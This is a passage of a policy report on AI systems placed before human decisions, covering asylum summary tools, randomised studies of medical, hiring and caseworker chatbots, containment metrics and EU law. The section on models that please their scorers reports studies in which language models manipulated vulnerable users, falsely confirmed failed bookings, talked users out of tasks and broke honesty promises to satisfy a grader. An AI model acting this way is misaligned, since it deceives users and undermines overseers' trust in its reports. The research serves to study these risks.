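Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports the results of a six-month investigation. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but its evidence comes from ministers' answers and letters, and from freedom of information requests. The group says the policy tool and the summary tool both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model. All caseworkers have had the policy tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

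The Home Office had first tested the tools in a pilot. Evaluators removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers who had summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less getting through transcripts than a comparison group.

After the full launch, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first review. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, or 15% of the full sample.

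Open Rights Group contrasts these rates with the pilot's 9%. If the specialists chose summaries at random, their results are consistent with a true second-stage failure rate of 10% to 20%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from 9%. But the pilot and the later checks may have used different standards, so the comparison is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the tool got worse.

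The group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage depends on an estimate of 70,000 cases, since the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 is enough to give a rough error rate even from a very large total, but it does little to help claimants whose faulty summaries nobody checked.

The way specialists score a summary may be a bigger problem. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail it. An accurate summary could therefore omit the threat that made someone flee and still pass.

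Ministers mainly answer that caseworkers still read all the evidence and that managers check this each month. If so, a caseworker should catch a serious omission. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved by reading transcripts faster, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This slightly overstates the point, because a good summary can help someone read the full text more quickly. But the pilot's summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, which would have made them harder to check.

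The totals don't show the promised increase in speed either. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the average number of first decisions per month from April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could explain this, so the figures are weak evidence for or against the tool.

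The policy tool gets less scrutiny because a minister confirmed in August that its testing had stopped. The Home Office plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It says it is completing the missing entries in the government's public register of algorithms. When a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group criticised the tools in March 2026, a Home Office spokesperson said that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would make the decisions, Newswav reported.

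Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell asylum seekers when it has used AI in considering their claim. They can correct the record of their interview, but according to Illingworth they can't see the summary. Asylum seekers, who are best placed to notice a fact missing from the summary, therefore can't point it out before the caseworker decides.

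## What do experiments show about AI that people meet before a human decides?

The Social Security phone agent arrived along with a new phone platform and extra staff, so nobody can say how much of the shorter wait it caused. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who deals with the AI. Recent ones have tested a chatbot for hospital patients, AI tools for job applicants and a chatbot for benefits caseworkers. In the hospital experiment and one hiring experiment, the AI changed humans' later decisions without making any itself. More applicants got jobs in that hiring experiment. None of the experiments measured benefit take-up.

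### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Some patients received a link to the chatbot when they booked an appointment online, usually about a day ahead. It asked about their symptoms and gave them general medical information. Doctors then saw each patient for about nine minutes and made all the decisions about medicines and tests.

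The experiment randomised both doctors and patients. Of the 179 doctors, 117 could see patients who had the chatbot, and the other 62 could not. A random half of the patients who booked with the 117 doctors got the chatbot link. The main comparison was between patients of the same doctors with and without the link, and covered 11,666 completed visits. There were another 6,010 visits to the 62 doctors whose patients did not have the chatbot.

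The extra group of 62 doctors made it possible to check whether the chatbot also affected patients who never had it. A doctor who sees three patients in a row ask about the side effects of antibiotics might become more cautious with a fourth who never had the chatbot. Comparing patients of that doctor would then understate the chatbot's effect. If doctors often reacted this way, patients without the link would get fewer prescriptions from the 117 doctors than from the 62. Chen and colleagues found no such difference.

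The chatbot usually warned patients about medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without a warning. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients brought up ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 59% of its replies.

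The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change detectably. The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that the chatbot influenced doctors by changing what patients said or asked for.

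Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test. They sent the same patient messages to six widely used models, and all six recommended tests much more freely than medicines. But when the models mentioned a medicine, they recommended it without any warning between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. That range is good evidence that design choices affect the advice, but weaker evidence that fear of liability drives those choices, because a developer who cared only about patients might also warn them not to take antibiotics without seeing a doctor.

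### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had the link, or 17%. The 4.6-point fall is therefore the effect of offering the chatbot, averaged over everyone who got the link, including the large majority who ignored it. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide by the share who did:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

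The same calculation for tests gives about 16 points. Both versions describe the same missing prescriptions. A 4.6% fall across 5,828 visits and a 27% fall across 998 visits each come to about 268 visits.

The smaller number is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot, provided its patients would use the chatbot about as often as those in the experiment did. The larger number describes only the kind of patient who chose to use this chatbot, and it may not hold for others because users were more likely to be young, male, employed and visiting for the first time.

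The division also assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who didn't open the chatbot. If the link prompted some of them to ask a different chatbot, 27 points is too high. Also, 27 points is a large effect for visits that averaged only about 1.2 exchanges in the logs. The effect of the offer is the safer figure to quote because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Why nobody knows whether patients were better off

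Doctors in China have long overprescribed antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement. But patients may also have needed some of the medicines that were no longer prescribed. The extra tests could have caught illnesses early or wasted money. To find out whether these changes were beneficial, researchers would need to know which prescriptions and tests were medically appropriate, or follow patients' health, and they could do neither with the hospital's records.

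The evidence is mixed. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but this result is only marginally significant, and patients may stay away for reasons other than recovery. In a survey, 84.5% of patients with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. But only 13% of patients answered the survey. The records show no difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

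Patients with the link were also no more likely to miss their appointments, so the chatbot didn't change who reached the doctor, at least among people who had already booked. It changed what patients knew and expected when they got there, which is the least visible of the four ways a front end can affect a result.

An auditor who reviewed only the doctors' decisions would probably miss this. The medical record lists the diagnosis, the drugs and the tests, but not what the patient read the night before. If the hospital had given every patient the link to the chatbot, the auditor would have seen prescribing fall and testing rise, and might well have credited or blamed the doctors. Doctors who listen to their patients would have changed the most, and the auditor could mistake that for a difference in skill. To find the cause, the auditor would have to read the chatbot's replies or compare patients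 who had it with patients who didn't.

### AI interviewers and human recruiters

The largest hiring experiment took place in the Philippines, where the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was filling entry-level customer service jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. It worked from the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed each interview and the applicant's score on a standard test, and decided whether to offer a job.

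Applicants assigned to the AI did better at every stage than those assigned to humans. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than humans, and many had expected it to do worse.

| Per 1,000 applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 97 | 87 |
| Started the job | 66 | 56 |
| Still employed after a month | 54 | 46 |

One explanation is that the AI gave applicants more chance to show what they could do. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human interviewers were much more likely to stop early because an applicant seemed not to meet a requirement. Human interviewers can therefore create friction too, and an audit of job offers alone wouldn't reveal how many interviews were cut short.

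Another possibility is that recruiters were more lenient when they reviewed the AI's interviews. They scored these applicants higher than the ones they had interviewed themselves, mainly by giving fewer low scores. If they had become careless, the extra hires should have turned out worse, but about 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, whether the AI or a recruiter had interviewed them. The current version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

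About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. The average gain already includes these interviews, but some applicants still lost out. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, applicants could book AI interviews sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

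When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This may overstate their preference for it, because the AI itself phoned people who hadn't chosen in time and asked them to decide. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human. In a survey that 14% of the invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human.

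PSG supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. Random assignment and a preregistered plan limit how much these ties could have influenced the main results. A bigger problem with applying the results elsewhere is that PSG hired anyone who met a quality standard and matched an opening, so one person's offer didn't necessarily take a job from someone else. If an employer has a single vacancy, better interviews can change who is hired but not the number of people hired.

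### Who finishes the application?

Applicants can also drop out at the AI interview, before any recruiter sees them. In one of the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), about 25% of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Yet recruiters who received the AI's reports picked candidates with weaker résumés and stronger AI-assessed skills. The interview could therefore help the skilled candidate with a poor résumé whom Bower and colleagues described, but only if that candidate finished it.

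Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured this kind of loss directly. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications and randomly varied the next step:

- Of the applicants who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so.
- Of those invited to a live interview on Zoom, 68% took part.
- Of those asked to record answers to set questions, with nobody at the other end, 40% finished.

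Clicking a link takes almost no effort, so the live interview is a fairer comparison for the recorded one. The live group had only 94 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%, but even 59% is far above 40%. The recorded interviews put off strong candidates too. Among applicants in the top quarter by résumé score, 40% finished a recorded interview and 70% took part in a live one.

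AI wasn't the main reason applicants failed to complete the recorded interview. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their recording and others that people would. The completion rate was three percentage points lower in the AI groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 606 people in similar lines of work, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the process was less fair and expected more competition. An auditor who tested only the scoring software would therefore miss the cause of most of the dropout.

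Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. Given the mix of applicants, that works out to roughly 37% of women and 42% of men, a ratio of about 0.88. This would pass the usual 0.80 test, but the gap could combine with small gaps at later steps to make a larger one.

The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on those based on professional recruiters' scores. An employer could thus lose women by requiring a recording, then shortlist more of those who remained by letting AI score it. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting how applicants' careers went over the next year.

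An earlier experiment found that telling applicants AI will assess them can change who completes an application. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job. They told a random subset of applicants that AI would assess them and the rest that a hiring team would. Nothing else differed. The gap between men's and women's completion rates was 36% smaller in the AI group, because more women finished and fewer men did. The number and quality of completed applications didn't fall. Surveys suggested that some women expected less bias from AI than from people.

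That expectation had some basis. In a companion experiment, human assessors scored women lower than men when they could see applicants' names, but not when the names were hidden. The gap also disappeared when assessors saw both the names and an AI score.

The 36% figure is the share of the gap that closed, and part of that change came from men who gave up, so it does not mean that 36% more women applied. The paper also reports the change as about 30 percentage points relative to men. Both figures can be right only if the original gap was more than 80 points, so the 30 is probably a percentage of something else.

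The later experiment, run in 2024, didn't replicate this result. Telling people that AI would assess their recorded interview didn't make women more likely to finish it, relative to men. The jobs were different, and people's views of AI may have been too, since the earlier experiment ran in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT. An employer would be unwise to count on either reaction without measuring it.

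### When the caseworker's chatbot is wrong

The experiment closest to Denise's situation studied the kind of people who might help her apply. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who advise clients on SNAP and other programmes but don't decide who gets them. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

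Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers answered the test questions without a chatbot and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers built these suggestions into the test in advance so they could set the share that were correct, from 53% to 100%. On average, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 points. Chatbots that were at least 96% accurate raised it by 27 points, and the least accurate ones raised it by eight.

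Gosciak and colleagues looked at the effect of wrong suggestions on 35 questions where real AI models had made mistakes. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. Because a correct suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one took away about 19, a chatbot would need to be right only slightly more than a third of the time to raise average accuracy on these questions.

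A chatbot has to be much more accurate on easy questions, where it would need to be right more than 80% of the time just to avoid doing harm. Caseworkers got 75% of these questions right on their own. A correct suggestion added only ten percentage points, and a wrong one cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. The threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it shows how a chatbot that improves average accuracy can still hurt clients with simple cases. For comparison, the real chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a sample of the same questions when it had to answer in its own words.

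Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because trained staff can stop a bad answer from reaching a client, but the caseworkers often didn't. How accurate they thought the chatbot was had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also ignored much of its correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Having a human check the chatbot's answers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the human can't tell which answers to doubt.

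The test conditions favoured the chatbot more than real work would, because nobody had to work out what to ask or type a question. A 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations, gives some idea of the difference. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, ran the pilot, and its staff also worked on the randomised trial. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it, that use declined over time, and that the evidence on whether it reduced caseworkers' own burdens was inconclusive.

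### What these results can say about benefits

Gosciak and colleagues didn't measure take-up because it depends on so much that happens after a caseworker answers a question. The evidence discussed so far includes no randomised trial or staged launch of a chatbot that measured take-up. One may exist, but such studies seem to be rare. Branco, Gomes and colleagues write that systematic assessments of what chatbots do in public administration "remain scarce" (*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, 2026). There are also fewer chatbots to study in SNAP, since Rutgers reports that the programme's websites rarely offer them.

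The hospital result shows that an AI's advice can change a professional's decision even when the professional never uses the AI. The same mechanism applies to benefits decisions, but the size of the effect probably depends on how much discretion the professional has. A doctor can choose whether to prescribe, while a SNAP worker has to apply fixed rules to the facts in the file, so a chatbot would mostly affect the decision by changing which facts get there. Disability claims leave more to judgement, so how an applicant describes a bad day could matter a good deal. We can't infer from the hospital result which way a chatbot would shift these decisions, because that depends on what it tells people.

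The gap between offering a tool and people using it does carry over, so expectations should be modest. Suppose an agency offers a chatbot to 10,000 eligible people who haven't applied. If 17% use it, as in the hospital, and it leads one in ten of those users to apply, the agency gets 170 more applications. Even if all of them succeed, enrolment in this group rises by 1.7 points, compared with about 12 from the Pennsylvania letters offering phone help. A chatbot could do better if more people used it, but a high success rate among its users wouldn't be enough.

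The hiring results are harder to transfer to SNAP. Federal rules don't let an AI conduct a SNAP interview, but an AI could go through the same topics with applicants beforehand, and the Philippine experiment suggests it might cover them more reliably than a hurried person would. The 40% completion rate for recorded interviews comes from technology workers who could apply elsewhere. SNAP applicants have no other office to try, so they might be more willing to finish a recorded interview, or they might find it harder because they have less time and worse phones.

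Caseworkers can check an answer against their training or with colleagues. Denise, alone with a chatbot on her break, would probably find a wrong answer even harder to spot. But without the chatbot she may have no adviser at all, not even one who gets half the hard questions right. A fairly accurate chatbot could therefore help her more than it helped the caseworkers on hard questions, such as how to prove her rent without a lease. It could still harm her if it got a simple question wrong, such as whether people with jobs can apply.

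## Can an AI system turn people away without anyone intending it?

If a chatbot wrongly tells Denise that people with jobs can't apply, a reviewer who reads its answers can find the mistake. The problem is harder to notice when turning people away improves the numbers that managers use to judge the system.

Suppose 100 people contact an agency's chatbot. It can solve 60 of their problems, and the other 40 people need a human. If it transfers all 40, its containment rate is 60%. If it keeps asking them questions until half of them hang up, the rate rises to 80%, although the chatbot hasn't solved any more problems.

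| | Solved by the chatbot | Passed to a human | Hung up | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers everyone it can't help | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Asks more questions first | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Solves 20 more problems | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

A manager with a target of 75% would reject the first version and accept the second, which leaves 20 people without help. The third version is a real improvement, but it has the same containment rate as the second and sends the same number of people to staff.

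### High containment can be good news

Sometimes a high rate does mean the system answered people's questions. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) replaced a company's scripted support bot with an AI agent for questions about its referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the share that closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, much like the rise in the example.

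Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9% with the new agent, when it should have risen if the agent had simply worn people down. Expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations that they checked, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. This is good evidence that the service improved, though people who give up for good don't come back either. Stoianov and colleagues warn that a closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem.

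In the simulated calls of *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), AI phone agents completed only 29.1% of tasks, but they transferred just 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones to a human. The test was designed for agents to handle every task alone, so a transfer wasn't the right response at the start of a call. It would still have helped a real caller after the agent had failed.

### Scripts, defaults and training

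An organisation can end up with the second version in the table without anyone intending it. Managers may adjust scripts until the measure improves, the organisation may keep a supplier's default settings, or a model trained on the measure may learn to deter people. Companies' own records show that friction can raise the measure and that some billing rules count silence as success. The evidence that models can learn to deter people comes from simulations. The claim that any of this has kept eligible people from a public benefit is an inference.

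The best evidence on the first route comes from Intercom, which sells an AI support agent called Fin. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes an experiment in late 2024 that added delays of 5 to 20 seconds to a random 10% of conversations. The resolution rate, Intercom's main business measure, rose by up to two percentage points. Most of the gain came from "assumed resolutions", in which someone receives an answer and leaves without rating it or asking for a human. Tabacof had expected this because delays make more people leave.

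The delay may also have made some users happier. The share of users who clicked to confirm that an answer had helped rose by 0.4 percentage points at the longer delays, and negative feedback didn't increase. Tabacof suspects that a slower reply seems more thoughtful.

Intercom charges for each resolution, so a slower Fin would have earned it slightly more. Intercom made Fin faster anyway because it thought its customers would want a better experience for their users. The largest speed-up hurt Fin's results at first, and fixing this took several rounds of work. Tabacof now attributes part of the problem to the shorter wait itself. A team that kept only changes that raised the resolution rate could have discarded the speed-up even if no one wanted users to wait.

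Billing rules can create the same pressure. Intercom currently charges $0.99 per resolution and counts a resolution when a customer leaves after an answer, even if the customer was frustrated. It also counts one when a customer asks for a person, is asked for more details and then stops replying, if the business has turned on the setting that collects those details. SparrowDesk, another supplier, also bills for an assumed resolution after 24 hours without a reply.

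In the example, a supplier with this price would earn $59.40 from the 60 solved problems. If the 20 people who hung up had each received a useless answer just before leaving, the supplier would earn $79.20. Intercom limits this by not charging when a customer ignores a clarifying question, or when Fin passes a frustrated customer to a human by default. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

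An organisation can also take on other friction when it adopts a supplier's product. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which provides support services to colleges, and learned that each client sets the steps for identifying and resolving a request, and that some requests go to the client's own experts. An agency that copied another client's steps could make people go through several failed attempts before a transfer, without considering who would give up along the way. However, the steps need not make the service worse. In Dada and colleagues' model, adding a chatbot can improve service by changing how long staff should work on a problem before they transfer it.

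Caution can carry over in the same way. A benefits chatbot as cautious as the hospital chatbot in Sichuan might tell everyone to check with an official before applying. This advice would protect the supplier from blame for a wrong answer but could delay Denise's application.

### A better score from different cases

The third route depends on an idea that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested with small learning systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They considered software that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. The software can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call the second effect "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that a system's own behaviour changes the mix of cases it receives.

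A benefits chatbot could raise its success rate if people with complex cases stopped using it. Developers might try to prevent this by scoring each conversation separately, so that the system isn't rewarded for keeping someone with a complex case from coming back. Krueger and colleagues tested whether rewarding only immediate results reliably works.

In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round, so a program that always defected averaged −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperated averaged zero. Training counted only the current round, so the program should have defected, and it did when trained with the standard method.

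Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often learned to cooperate. The selection favoured programs that benefited from their own earlier moves, although each program's training still ignored the future. A different short-sighted method failed in three of five runs even without such selection.

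They also built a toy news service in which readers' interests and loyalty changed with the articles they saw. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the simulated readership faster. Krueger and colleagues had built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can strengthen them but is weak evidence of how often they occur in real services. They also tried moving the recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

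An organisation makes a similar selection when it tries several chatbots and keeps the one with the best monthly figures. It may choose a version that looks best partly because difficult users have stopped coming. In its delay test, Intercom assigned each conversation at random, so a user who came back could get a different version. This reduces how much a version's figures can benefit from its influence on later visits, but they can still improve when someone gives up during the conversation.

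Later work treats the problem more broadly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that change their own data, gives the example of a hospital triage system that alters which patients arrive. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that developers mostly test language models on fixed sets of inputs, although people change how they write to a model and use it less after seeing it make mistakes. A fixed test would miss people who stop using the model. Neither paper provides evidence that a public agency's chatbot has learned to drive people away.

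### Models that learn to please whoever scores them

Experiments with language models have produced something closer to deterrence. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, the model played a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to identify those users from details about them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for toxic language and excessive agreement with users showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

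In another experiment, the model's travel-booking tool always failed. Users tended to rate the model badly when it reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had worked. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Someone reading that reply on its own could easily take it for friendly advice.

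Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose situations where they expected trouble. The results show that a model can learn to turn people away when doing so earns better ratings, but they don't show how often this happens in actual use.

More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a related tendency in a much larger model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that didn't include safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. Other copies learned the reverse.

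The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the grader supposedly rewarded had a much larger effect later in training. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 studies in which models trained to exploit flaws in their scoring went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

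They didn't test customer service. If a model with this tendency learned that its grader counted closed conversations, it might close them even when that harmed the user, but this is a prediction. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a milder shortcut in simulated telecom support, where an agent could make progress by using its own tools or by getting the customer to do something. Ordinary training favoured the easier option and weakened the agent's use of its tools, and a modified training method counteracted this. In a benefits office, the same shortcut would leave applicants to find information that the agent could have looked up.

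Companies already train models on this kind of measure. In March 2026, Intercom announced its own model for Fin, trained on "real resolution outcomes", according to VentureBeat. The model resolved 73.1% of issues, about two points more than the best general models in the comparison. Intercom had once achieved a similar gain by adding a delay, but the new model was faster, so delay can't explain this one. Intercom says the training taught the model to recognise when a customer is still frustrated. VentureBeat doesn't report whether the training counted assumed resolutions as successes, which would determine how much it rewarded the model for turning people away.

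Stoianov and colleagues chose a different target. Before bonuses and penalties, their agent's score for a written answer was:

score = accuracy × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

Accuracy is the share of the agent's claims that its evidence supports. Coverage is how much of the useful, verifiable content in a human operator's reply also appears in the agent's answer. A fully accurate answer scores 0.3 if it includes none of that content and 1 if it includes all of it. When Stoianov and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, the agent gave more evasive answers.

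Even this design could discourage some useful transfers. In training, a transfer to a human earned no reward unless it met certain conditions, such as the customer having asked for a person. Someone who needed a human but didn't ask for one might therefore have found it harder to reach one. The fall in repeat contact suggests this wasn't a widespread problem.

### When wrongful payments cost more than wrongful exclusion

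An agency can face the same incentive without using AI. A US law passed in 2025 will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment errors are too high. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will pay at least 5% of their benefit spending (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

The payment error rate is the amount a state overpaid or underpaid, as a percentage of all the benefits it issued. Underpaying Denise would count toward this rate, but losing her before she applied would not. Federal quality control also checks a sample of refusals for improper denials, but the new charge depends on the payment error rate.

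Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits, with 60% going to simple cases and 40% to complex ones. Its payment error rate is 3% for simple cases and 14% for complex ones, or 7.4% overall, so it owes at least $50 million. If half the complex cases disappear, the overall rate falls to 5.75% and the state owes nothing, even though staff handle each kind of case no more accurately than before.

This arithmetic doesn't show that any state has turned people away for this reason. Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP to avoid the new costs. Those choices would at least be visible, but a phone line or chatbot that loses complex cases could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

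AI could also reduce this pressure. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system that flags possible errors in case files for staff to check before the state pays. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by predicted risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The simulation assumes that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the files and that 80% of its flags would be right. Those assumptions still need testing on real cases, and the AI couldn't find income that an applicant had never reported. But if it worked roughly as assumed, a state could reduce its payment errors and keep its complex cases.

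## Do AI laws cover systems that make no decision?

Several recent laws regulate software that helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job. They mostly apply when the software makes or influences a decision, so they may not cover a system that causes people to drop out before anyone decides.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a chatbot that gives incomplete answers and rarely transfers anyone to a human. Eligibility workers decide every application. Denise asks the chatbot whether people with jobs can get food assistance, receives an answer that doesn't mention how to file, and gives up. Most of these AI laws probably don't cover that chatbot, though they often do if it assesses her eligibility or sends its assessment to the worker. By contrast, laws that prohibit discouraging applicants or give people a right to reach a human apply to the conversation itself.

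### When an earlier score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right would seem not to apply when an agency's workers decide every application.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant might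 never have got a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

A court can therefore treat an earlier step as the legal decision. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that asks Denise about her income, marks her as probably ineligible and sends that result to a worker who nearly always follows it. In the test case, though, the chatbot sends the worker nothing. Only Denise relies on its answer, whereas in SCHUFA someone else relied on a score to make a decision about the applicant.

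A lawyer could argue that refusing to transfer Denise is itself an automated decision with a significant effect on her. That argument goes well beyond what the Court decided. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed revising Article 22, so its wording may change.

### Which benefits systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows AI systems intended for certain high-risk uses but sets extra requirements for them on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count. One listed use is "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits" on behalf of a public authority. Another is to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

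A system that only evaluates eligibility is on the high-risk list even if a person decides every application, and a supplier can't take it off the list just by requiring someone to approve the results. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as shown in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

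The question is therefore whether the supplier intends the chatbot to evaluate eligibility. The Commission's examples for public benefits include chatbots that answer staff, but none that answers applicants. The other examples suggest how it might classify different versions:

- A chatbot that only explains the general rules probably isn't high-risk, because it doesn't assess anyone.
- A system that uses anonymised data to match people with support services and fill in their applications isn't high-risk, according to the Commission.
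- A chatbot that takes Denise's income and household size and tells her she probably doesn't qualify could well be high-risk. The Commission classifies even a system that invites people to health screening as high-risk if it checks their eligibility first.
- A system that evaluates applications and puts them in order of priority is high-risk, partly because it affects when people get help.

A chatbot doesn't become high-risk by giving incomplete answers and rarely transferring callers. A vague chatbot could keep hundreds of eligible people from applying and still not have to meet the extra requirements for high-risk systems, while one that gave accurate personal estimates might have to meet them all. A supplier could avoid those requirements by making its chatbot less specific, but Denise would then know less about whether to apply.

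The Commission's reasons for regulating benefits systems apply to the chatbot more clearly than the legal definition does. One concern is that a faulty system could wrongly judge someone ineligible, and a chatbot that wrongly tells Denise she can't apply causes much the same harm. The difference is that she can ignore the chatbot and apply anyway, but that only helps if she suspects the answer is wrong.

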